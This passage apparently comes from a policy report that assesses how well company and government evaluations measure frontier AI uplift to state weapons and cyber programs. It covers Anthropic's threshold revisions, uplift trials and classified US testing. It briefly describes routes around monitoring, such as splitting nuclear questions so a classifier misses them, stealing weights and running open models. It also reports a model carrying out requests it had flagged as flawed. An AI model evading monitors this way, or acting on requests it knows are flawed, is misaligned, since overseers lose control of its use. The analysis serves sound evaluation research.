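All these reports depend on what each company can observe and manages to detect. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated actors may choose open models or other providers. Some groups already divide their work between providers. In 2025, the operators of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to prepare automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Google also reports that attackers use intermediaries and automated registration to hide who is behind an account.

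Differences in which groups use a company's AI service, and which of them it detects, can heavily skew the company's evidence. In an invented example, 50 careless groups and 50 careful ones all use AI. Eighty percent of the careless groups use the company's service, and it detects half of those, or 20 groups. Only 20% of the careful groups use the service, and the company detects a tenth of those, or one group. Careless groups then make up 20 of the 21 known cases, though they are only half of all the groups. If careful groups are also more capable, as seems likely, the company's reports will make state hackers look less skilled than they are.

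Selection can also make the threat look worse. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic studied used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The Last Ones tests something close to the second activity. The low figure could mean that few attackers get that far, that they use other tools when they do, or that Anthropic detects this use less often. The reports do not show which is right.

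None of the cases has a control group. Anthropic tries to assess uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it cannot observe the same attackers working without AI. It also says that its 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on the stronger Mythos or Fable models. The record of real misuse therefore mostly covers models weaker than those that score highest on The Last Ones.

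A state can avoid all this monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own computers. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models it had tested were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That lag matters little to a program that plans in years and wants to keep its work out of a company's logs.

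## What a limited test can show: the novel-weapons threshold

Monitoring catches misuse only after people have started using a model, so a developer has to judge the danger from tests before release. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not have the time, skill or money to get the model to show it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Let s be the chance that the developer's test would find the ability if the model had it, and suppose that the test never gives a false alarm. One success then settles the matter, however small s is. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

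0.3 × (1 − s) / [0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7].

| Chance that the test finds the ability if the model has it (s) | Chance that the model has it after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The value of s depends on which actor the testers stand in for. Ten biologists with a week might have a 90% chance of finding what a small group could do with a model, but only a 20% chance of finding what a state program could do with it after years of work. If they found nothing dangerous, that would be strong evidence about the small group but very weak evidence about the state.

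Successes are also less certain in biology than in software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic could not check by experiment whether the model's biological designs would work. A success therefore means that experts found a plan convincing. If they would also accept 5% of the plans from a model without the ability, and s is 20%, a success raises the probability that the model has the ability from 30% to 63%, rather than to 100%.

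### When a failure still counts

A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the testers worked hard to bring that ability out. Anthropic ran most of its human tests on versions of its models without the usual safety training, and gave participants web search and research tools. This removes the most obvious reason for missing an ability, but the software around a model can also greatly affect its results. On a code-optimization task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers with only the standard software would have measured less than half the speedup the model could achieve.

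A wide margin below the threshold also helps, because better elicitation can raise a model's score by only a limited amount. OpenAI's extra methods for improving gpt-oss at cyber tasks added at most four percentage points. Similar methods might close a three-point gap but would not close a 30-point one. The margin has to cover everything the actor could add, so a developer needs a wider one to rule out help for a state, which can also fine-tune the model on private data, than to rule out help for a novice.

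Every route to a weapon requires certain steps, so a model's failure at one of them counts against all the routes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls a test based on this idea a rule-out evaluation. A model that does badly on the test falls below the threshold, but a good result only means that the test no longer provides evidence that the model is below it.

However, whether an actor can avoid a task depends on the actor. A novice who relies on a model for everything needs it to be competent at every step. A state program can have its own staff do the steps the model does badly, so a rule-out test built around a novice may rule out nothing for a state.

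Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had become the first Anthropic model to pass the lower mark on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the highest weapons threshold were mostly saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. It therefore relied on expert judgment and uplift trials, which are slower and usually involve only a few people.

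### From state programs to world-leading specialists

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it was working under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company's highest weapons threshold, then called CBRN-4, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by substantially uplifting "moderately-resourced state programs," which it could do by enabling new weapon designs, making existing processes much faster or greatly lowering technical barriers.

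Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but with a "substantial degree of uncertainty." It warned that showing clearly that a model is below the threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime." One reason, which applies particularly to states, was that Anthropic had a limited understanding of the actors, the abilities that would matter to them, and how those abilities would translate into real risk. This was partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

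The company replaced the policy later that month with a version dated 24 February, and changed the threshold again in a version dated 26 May (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| Policy version | Actor | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "Moderately-resourced state programs" | Substantially uplift them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them make and use novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
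| 3.3 (May 2026) | A "well-resourced team" | Stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

The February version introduced the name CB-2, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold, and made a state one possible actor among several. An even earlier wording, which Anthropic quotes in the Mythos Preview card, used the state as the standard of comparison, not as the user. To meet that threshold, the model would have to help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

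In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" of the February wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant actors significant help, because they made people more productive. The company said it had in mind a much larger change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the policy to match. Version 3.3 changed the test to whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise throughout the process, from design to use.

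Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it meant by the earlier threshold. It believes that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one, according to a statement reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic made this judgment on its own and that outside reviewers might disagree.

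The argument does not show that the change was only a clarification, because a model below the old threshold would also be below the new one if the new one were higher. Anthropic would have to argue the reverse, that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. This is doubtful for a model that makes expert teams much faster without replacing any of the experts, because the 2025 wording listed a substantial acceleration of existing processes as one way to cross the threshold.

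The change matters most for states that already have weapons specialists. Version 3.3 clearly covers a government with no world-leading specialist, because the model might do the work of the specialist it cannot recruit. Iraq, which drove out much of its expertise, would be an example. A government that already employs several such specialists is not covered in the same way, even if the model doubles their pace. Doubling their pace may shorten a program only a little, though, if it affects just one stage.

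There are good reasons for the new wording. If almost every useful model crosses a threshold, the threshold cannot help a company decide which models need more protection. A company that knows little about state programs cannot measure uplift to them, but it can test whether ordinary biologists with a model match an expert. The revision made the threshold easier to test, partly because it no longer names the actor that a test team is least able to imitate. Version 3.3 came only two weeks before the release of Mythos 5, but Anthropic had announced in April that a revision was likely, so the timing is not strong evidence that it changed the threshold to let a particular model through.

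### The tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's verdicts on the threshold in 2026 depended mostly on tests with people. The tasks produced written plans and no laboratory work.

| Model | Who took part, and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 20 molecular biology PhDs, some with the model and some with only the internet; up to 20 hours over three days | Scores about twice as high with the model, but no plan that experts broadly judged highly creative or likely to succeed |
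| Opus 4.6 | 10 PhD-level biologists with the model; 16 hours over three days | On average, 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18 in a written virology protocol |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model; 16 hours over three days | 4.3 critical failures on the same task |
| Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists with the model; up to 16 hours | No plan for a catastrophic scenario that graders judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
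| Mythos Preview | More than a dozen experts, who rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4 | Median rating of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 7 PhD chemists with the model and 3 with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift, with errors that a chemist had to correct |
| Mythos 5 | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
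| Mythos 5 | Six pairs, each with a PhD-level biologist and a language-model expert; 16 hours on a harmless task | Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs |

The virology protocol shows how much a result depends on the threshold a company chooses. Any one of the protocol's 18 critical failures would make the whole procedure fail. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of rising ability. In February, after more analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

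The stricter mark is defensible. In a simple model where all 18 points are independent and equally likely to fail, about one protocol in 180 has no failures when the average is 4.5, compared with about one in seven when the average is 1.8. Anthropic says the lower number better represents the problems people would face in turning a protocol into laboratory work. But moving the mark between two rounds of a test makes the margin hard to interpret.

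Comparing the mark with the average participant also understates what an organization could do, because a state program would start from the best protocol and could combine several. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. At 4.3 failures out of 18, a participant gets each point wrong about 24% of the time. If errors were independent, and the program's staff could tell which version of each step was right, two participants would both get a point wrong about 6% of the time. Their combined protocol would average about one critical failure, below the mark of 1.8, and combining three participants' protocols would reduce the average to about 0.25.

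Real errors are not independent, because some points are harder than others and people who use the same model will often repeat the same mistake. Staff who could always recognize the right version might not need the protocol. But a program with specialists could recognize it some of the time, and the trial did not measure this because it scored each participant's protocol separately.

The expert panel for Mythos Preview is stronger evidence than its size suggests. On its scale, 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like getting rare insights from a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have seen a plausible sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the panel, and no fewer than three people, had given a 4. None did, and only two biology experts gave a 3. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the chance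 of finding none of them on a panel of 13 would be only about 0.5%.

That calculation applies to experts like the virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers on the panel. It does not apply to scientists with years inside a weapons program, who might get more out of the model. The ratings can also overstate the model's help. Several evaluators found that it helped most where the user knew least, and one of them warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

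Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and picking out the best ideas. The company expected limited uplift for actors who could not already develop such weapons. It said it was uncertain how much the model could speed up the work of actors with existing expertise, a group that includes the strongest state programs. The company also measured uplift against the tools of 2023, a baseline that does not include a state's own laboratories, records and staff.

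CAISI, the US testing body, also had one week with Opus 4.6. It worked with other government partners to test whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and useful ideas in a national security setting.

### Mythos 5 and the well-resourced actor

In June 2026 Anthropic again concluded that its newest model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

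In February, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help already well-resourced actors produce novel weapons, and the risk was low but with substantial uncertainty. Four months later, Anthropic reported significant uplift to such actors but gave the same answer about the threshold. These two June statements are consistent under version 3.3, where the threshold depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, not on how much it helps a team that has one. Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic would have had to explain why significant uplift to a well-resourced actor was not substantial uplift to a state program.

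The strongest single piece of evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from a harmless exercise. Six pairs of participants had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were made up of general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

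At eight hours a day, 72.5 days is 580 hours, about 36 times as long as the exercise. The 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not a measurement, because no pairs did the exercise without AI. The ranking is also weak evidence. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. The results therefore support Anthropic's view that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, but they fit equally well with a task that needed little of it. Having a few pairs work without AI would have helped distinguish these explanations.

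The model did less well on the more direct tests. All five teams in the biological scenario trial chose the same broad kind of agent, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. The model helped them least with acquiring and producing the agent. Chemists reported arithmetic errors, inconsistent estimates and overly optimistic plans. An outside panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found the model better overall and more realistic than Mythos Preview. The panel also noted that the model often detected a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

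Anthropic reached its verdict mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new and because its strategic judgment was poor. The model tended to extend whatever plan the user gave it and to miss how errors add up over a long program. The company also expected real-world performance to lag behind test scores because, in its experience, getting the best science out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often many rounds of work.

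These are much better reasons to rule out help to a small group than help to a state. A state program has experts to supply ideas and reject bad ones, and time for as many rounds as it needs. In Anthropic's chemical tests, the model was more capable when its users had more expertise. Some other weaknesses may also be easy to fix, because the company expects better software and prompts to make the model invent fewer citations and forget constraints less often during long sessions.

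One automated test gives an idea of how much extra rounds of work help a model. In the normal version, a model had two hours and a million tokens to study a small set of measurements of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences would behave and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the field's American job market. Mythos 5 scored above their 90th percentile on prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. In another version, models also received reports on eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and had up to 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5 then improved on every measure except prediction across the full set of sequences. Anthropic took this to mean that the model becomes more capable in long projects where each round of results improves the next.

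Anthropic also considered states when it assessed its safeguards. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass sensitive biology requests to a weaker model, and limited the full version to vetted partners. But it thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a "significant chance" of getting the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

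### Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and inherited verdicts

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub in October that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 meets the CB-2 threshold. As with Fable 5, the company added protection without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. Opus 5.5's safeguards are broader than Opus 5's and also restrict biology research abilities that could do good as well as harm.

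Evaluators also use verdicts on the strongest models to judge weaker ones. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cannot be above the threshold because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, is not. For Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests and cited the results for three stronger models.

This saves a lot of work and is usually sound. But any mistake in the verdict on the strongest model carries over to the others, and the models don't rank in the same order on every task. On one part of the RNA test, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, although it was worse at using its predictions to design new sequences. An organization with many specialists could use each model for what it does best, so for a state, what matters is what all the available models can do together.

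### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers who examined the Mythos 5.1 results in September agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they questioned how strong the evidence was. The decision depended largely on the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a third of all such experts would give a model the top rating, a panel of three would include none of those experts about 30% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the panel of 13.

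They also suspected that Anthropic had not given the model enough resources on the RNA test, which still capped each attempt at two hours and a million tokens. They estimated that the human participants, who had two to three hours, received resources worth two to ten times as much. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how scores change with it. The earlier results for Mythos 5 support their suspicion, since a longer time limit, more tokens and past attempts together improved most scores.

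The reviewers' greatest concern was the lack of an independent check. Anthropic had let outsiders test a near-final version for some other risks, such as models acting on their own, but it disclosed no similar assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders did supply some of the evidence on these weapons. Deloitte ran a panel on Mythos 5, Dyno graded the sequence tests, and independent experts scored the plans, but Anthropic alone drew the conclusions.

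The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data behind a decision, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. They pointed to SecureBio, which has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, as a model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provides for external review of Risk Reports and covers the choice of reviewers, their access and the timing. The reviewers want the same for every major model. That would mean considerably more reviews, because Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report only every three to six months, and it released four models in the nine weeks from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

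A similar criticism was made of the case for Claude Opus 4.5, when the threshold was still about state programs. An outside AI safety researcher agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but said the system card alone would have left much more doubt. The judgment depended mostly on one written uplift trial, in which the model averaged 5.6 critical failures, not far above the mark of 4.5 that Anthropic had used in earlier rounds. The researcher was confident mainly because Opus 4.5 seemed to be a modest step beyond earlier models that had caused no alarm.

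Evidence of that kind is reasonable as long as the steps are small, but it gets weaker with each large jump, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 a significant gain over Mythos Preview. The researcher also suggested that Anthropic could simply admit that it was unable to evaluate these abilities well. The company has since moved some way in that direction, warning in February that a clear rule-out might soon be impossible and in April that its judgments relied increasingly on subjective impressions instead of easily interpreted results.

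Another proposal is to add intermediate warning levels below CB-2. The argument is that a company can show that a model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold by pointing to one step where it is weak, but showing that it has crossed requires evidence covering nearly the whole path from design to use, which the company cannot ethically test. Even a company acting in good faith will therefore tend to conclude that the model has not crossed, and any protection it adds will be at its own discretion.

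A warning level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would commit in advance to act when the measure reached a certain value. In the crop exercise, for example, a trigger set at a tenfold time saving would have been reached, because the graders estimated a 36-fold saving. The company would then have had to explain why it should not add safeguards.

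Anthropic already acts before a model crosses the threshold, as the filters on Fable 5 show. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it. Warning levels would turn some of this freedom into a commitment that outsiders could check. They would be hard to set, though, because every new model would trip a level that is too low, and one that is too high would have the same problem as CB-2. The measurements would still come from limited tests, so a state could reach a warning level with a model that had not reached it in Anthropic's trials.

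Warning levels could still correct one effect of the 2026 revisions. Under Version 3.3, a model that only makes an existing team of experts faster does not count, but it would count under a warning level defined by the time experts save. A state with its own specialists would probably want this kind of help most.

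## What classified testing adds and what it leaves out

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was unsure how much its model could help state programs, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Governments have that information and staff with the security clearance to use it. A classified test is one that a government runs, or helps a developer run, with secret data, cleared staff or secure facilities.

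Most of what the public knows about classified tests comes from the United States. The agency responsible for American nuclear weapons began testing Anthropic's models in 2024, and CAISI, the testing center in the Commerce Department, coordinates tests across the government. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has also had a leading role in testing what models can do in cyber operations.

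### How a classified test works

The developer first gives the government a model, often a version that customers never see. Anthropic gave American and British government testers several versions of its systems, ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them descriptions of its safeguards and their known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and scores from the software that screens conversations. An outside attacker would have to discover or steal most of this.

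An agency can use a company's model through a service that the company controls, install a copy on a government system, or use the model to test the security of classified networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Staff cannot safely type secret questions into a company's ordinary servers, so a test with secret data normally needs a copy in a secure facility. President Biden's October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to develop such facilities for nuclear and radiological tests. They were meant to handle secret weapons data and classified threat reports, and to have legal and technical arrangements for moving models in quickly. The memorandum set a goal of 120 days, but it does not show what the NNSA built.

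In classified testing, cleared specialists set the tasks and judge the answers. Secret material helps them most with the judging. A civilian expert can judge whether a plan looks convincing, but a weapons scientist may be able to compare it with one that worked. In the earlier example, experts wrongly accepted 5% of the plans from a model without a dangerous ability, and one accepted plan raised the probability that the model had the ability from 30% to 63%. If checking plans against secret material cuts the false acceptances to 1%, one accepted plan raises that probability to 90%.

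After a failure, however, the probability is about 26% with or without the key. Better judging makes a success stronger evidence, but a failure becomes more informative only if testers also draw out more of the model's ability.

In classified testing, the agency decides who may see the results. It may give the developer a version with the classified details removed, and the public may learn only that the test took place.

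### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The pilot program was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests.

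After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard, a classifier that would separate conversations about nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so the company tested the classifier on artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process.

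In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would flag none of 80 about 9% of the time.

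The classifier's false-alarm rate matters because most people who ask about nuclear subjects have ordinary reasons. Suppose the classifier screens 10,000 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 300 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were using deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Neither result shows much about whether it would catch a state's nuclear scientists, who could break a problem into ordinary-looking physics or engineering questions.

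The NNSA therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, but the agency's judgment of how much the model could help a weapons program stayed secret. The classifier also monitors only conversations on Anthropic's service, so it offers no protection against a state that runs a stolen copy or another developer's model. The secrecy has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its highest weapons threshold. The government's tests are now probably the main check on whether the company's models could help a state with nuclear weapons.

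### CAISI's taskforce and agreements

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The commerce secretary renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members, including the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together, covering nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others.

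The taskforce gives CAISI access to people it could not afford to employ. The center receives about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That is also RAND's upper budget figure for one ordinary operation by a leading cyber power.

Developers supply the models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

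Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that testing would take place in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements support such testing, so the 40 evaluations may include few classified ones or many. CAISI also ran them at different stages, testing Claude Opus 4.6 for a week before its release but Chinese models such as DeepSeek's after anyone could download them. The total measures the center's activity and doesn't show how hard it looked for abilities that would matter to a state.

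### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a larger role on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

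Under the voluntary part of the order, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory license or approval. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it adds nothing to tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

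Thirty days is more than four times as long as CAISI had with Opus 4.6. But even if the NSA assigned 100 people for the whole period, they would put in about a twelfth of the effort in RAND's ordinary state operation, which has 100 people for a year. The NSA may also have to divide its staff among several developers' models at once.

The administration met its deadline, announcing on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models." He did not name any company that had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

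The White House had already told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models. The government can test these without anyone's permission once they are public, as CAISI has done with Chinese ones. But it cannot use the 30 days before release to warn the developer, who cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. This is a serious gap for threats from states, because open models are the easiest for a state to download and train on its own data.

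### The reported order to stop publishing

A week after the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Republican Senator Ted Budd cited the article in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) and referred to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek had alerted businesses to security problems.

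The halt seems to have been real, but it did not cover everything at once. The joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July, after the reported order. In October Scale AI, a company that tests models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. But in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

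By then the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had no permanent director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could shape or suppress the center's findings. Others think the center could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

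### The test of Mythos on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, made a public claim about a classified test. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Later that month, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which NDTV carried. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's program for securing important software. The model identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems, some of them within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

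In both accounts the model found flaws quickly, but they differ on whether it got into the systems. The official's version is more specific, and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, so the cautious reading is that the test showed only that the model found flaws quickly. However, an official might have reasons to play down a weakness in classified systems, and neither account came with documents.

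The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them matters less when a model finds many flaws, because at least one is more likely to be usable. If a model finds 20 flaws in one system, and each has an independent 10% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one is usable is about 88%. Neither account gives the number of flaws, their severity or the number of systems tested. They also omit whether the model started inside the networks, and whether the NSA's own specialists would have found the same flaws as quickly. Without that last comparison, the test provides little evidence about uplift.

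In a letter to the administration that month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Many of the signers regularly used other models for security audits. If they are right, a state that cannot get Mythos may still be able to do much of the same work.

The NSA has also used the model for its own purposes. In April, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, according to Defense One, The New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These reports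 rest largely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the NSA may be learning what a model adds to a state's cyber program by using it in its own, which no company's test team can do.

### Which resources a classified test supplies

Government testers come much closer than a company to matching some of a state program's resources.

| Resource | What a classified test can supply | What it still lacks |
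|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 30 days before release under the executive order, or a year or more of testing after it | Years of work toward a single goal |
| Training | Models with their safeguards removed | Public evidence of custom training for the test |
| Data | Secret weapons data and classified reports on threats | The private records of a rival's program |
| Staff | Cleared specialists from more than ten agencies | Hundreds of people working full time on one model |
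| Laboratories | Partners that include ten national laboratories | Public evidence that tests included experiments |
| Intelligence | Real government networks and knowledge of how states attack | A rival's sources, footholds and choice of targets |

Cleared experts probably add more in some fields than in others. The United States still employs nuclear weapons scientists and runs cyber operations, so its testers include people who do the work they are judging. It has few people with comparable experience of biological weapons. Classified biology tests may draw on better information about threats than Anthropic's panels had, but their experts are probably mostly civilians or defensive researchers.

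The best American experts can be the wrong people for measuring uplift because their baseline is among the highest in the world. A model that adds nothing to their work could still help a country with a weaker program. For example, if American specialists can do all ten steps of a procedure and another state's staff can do eight, a model that explains the other two steps would help only the other state. A better design would have less experienced scientists use the model and cleared experts judge the results. An agency could also use intelligence on a rival to decide which steps to leave out of the participants' training, although it might guess wrong about what the rival lacks.

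Knowing a rival's aims would also help testers choose tasks. An American team can test a model on the networks and weapons that worry Americans, and intelligence reports may reveal some of what other governments are attempting. But a rival might want something its opponents have not thought of, or accept a crude weapon that American specialists would count as a failure.

Secret facilities have had less computing power than the resources of the US government would suggest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (May 2026) reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy the chips that spy agencies need to use the latest models fully. The report is about chips rather than a budget for testing models, and its sources were unnamed current and former officials, so the amount and purpose need confirmation. The Next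 Web described the money as funding for specialized federal data centers, and reported that the computing shortage had left agencies unable to fully install or test the latest models.

A shortage of chips weakens a test by limiting how many tokens a model can use. AISI found that models were still improving on its shorter cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, so an agency with fewer chips could miss an ability that AISI would find on ordinary servers. The NSA might then have better targets and judges than a public test team but elicit less of a model's ability.

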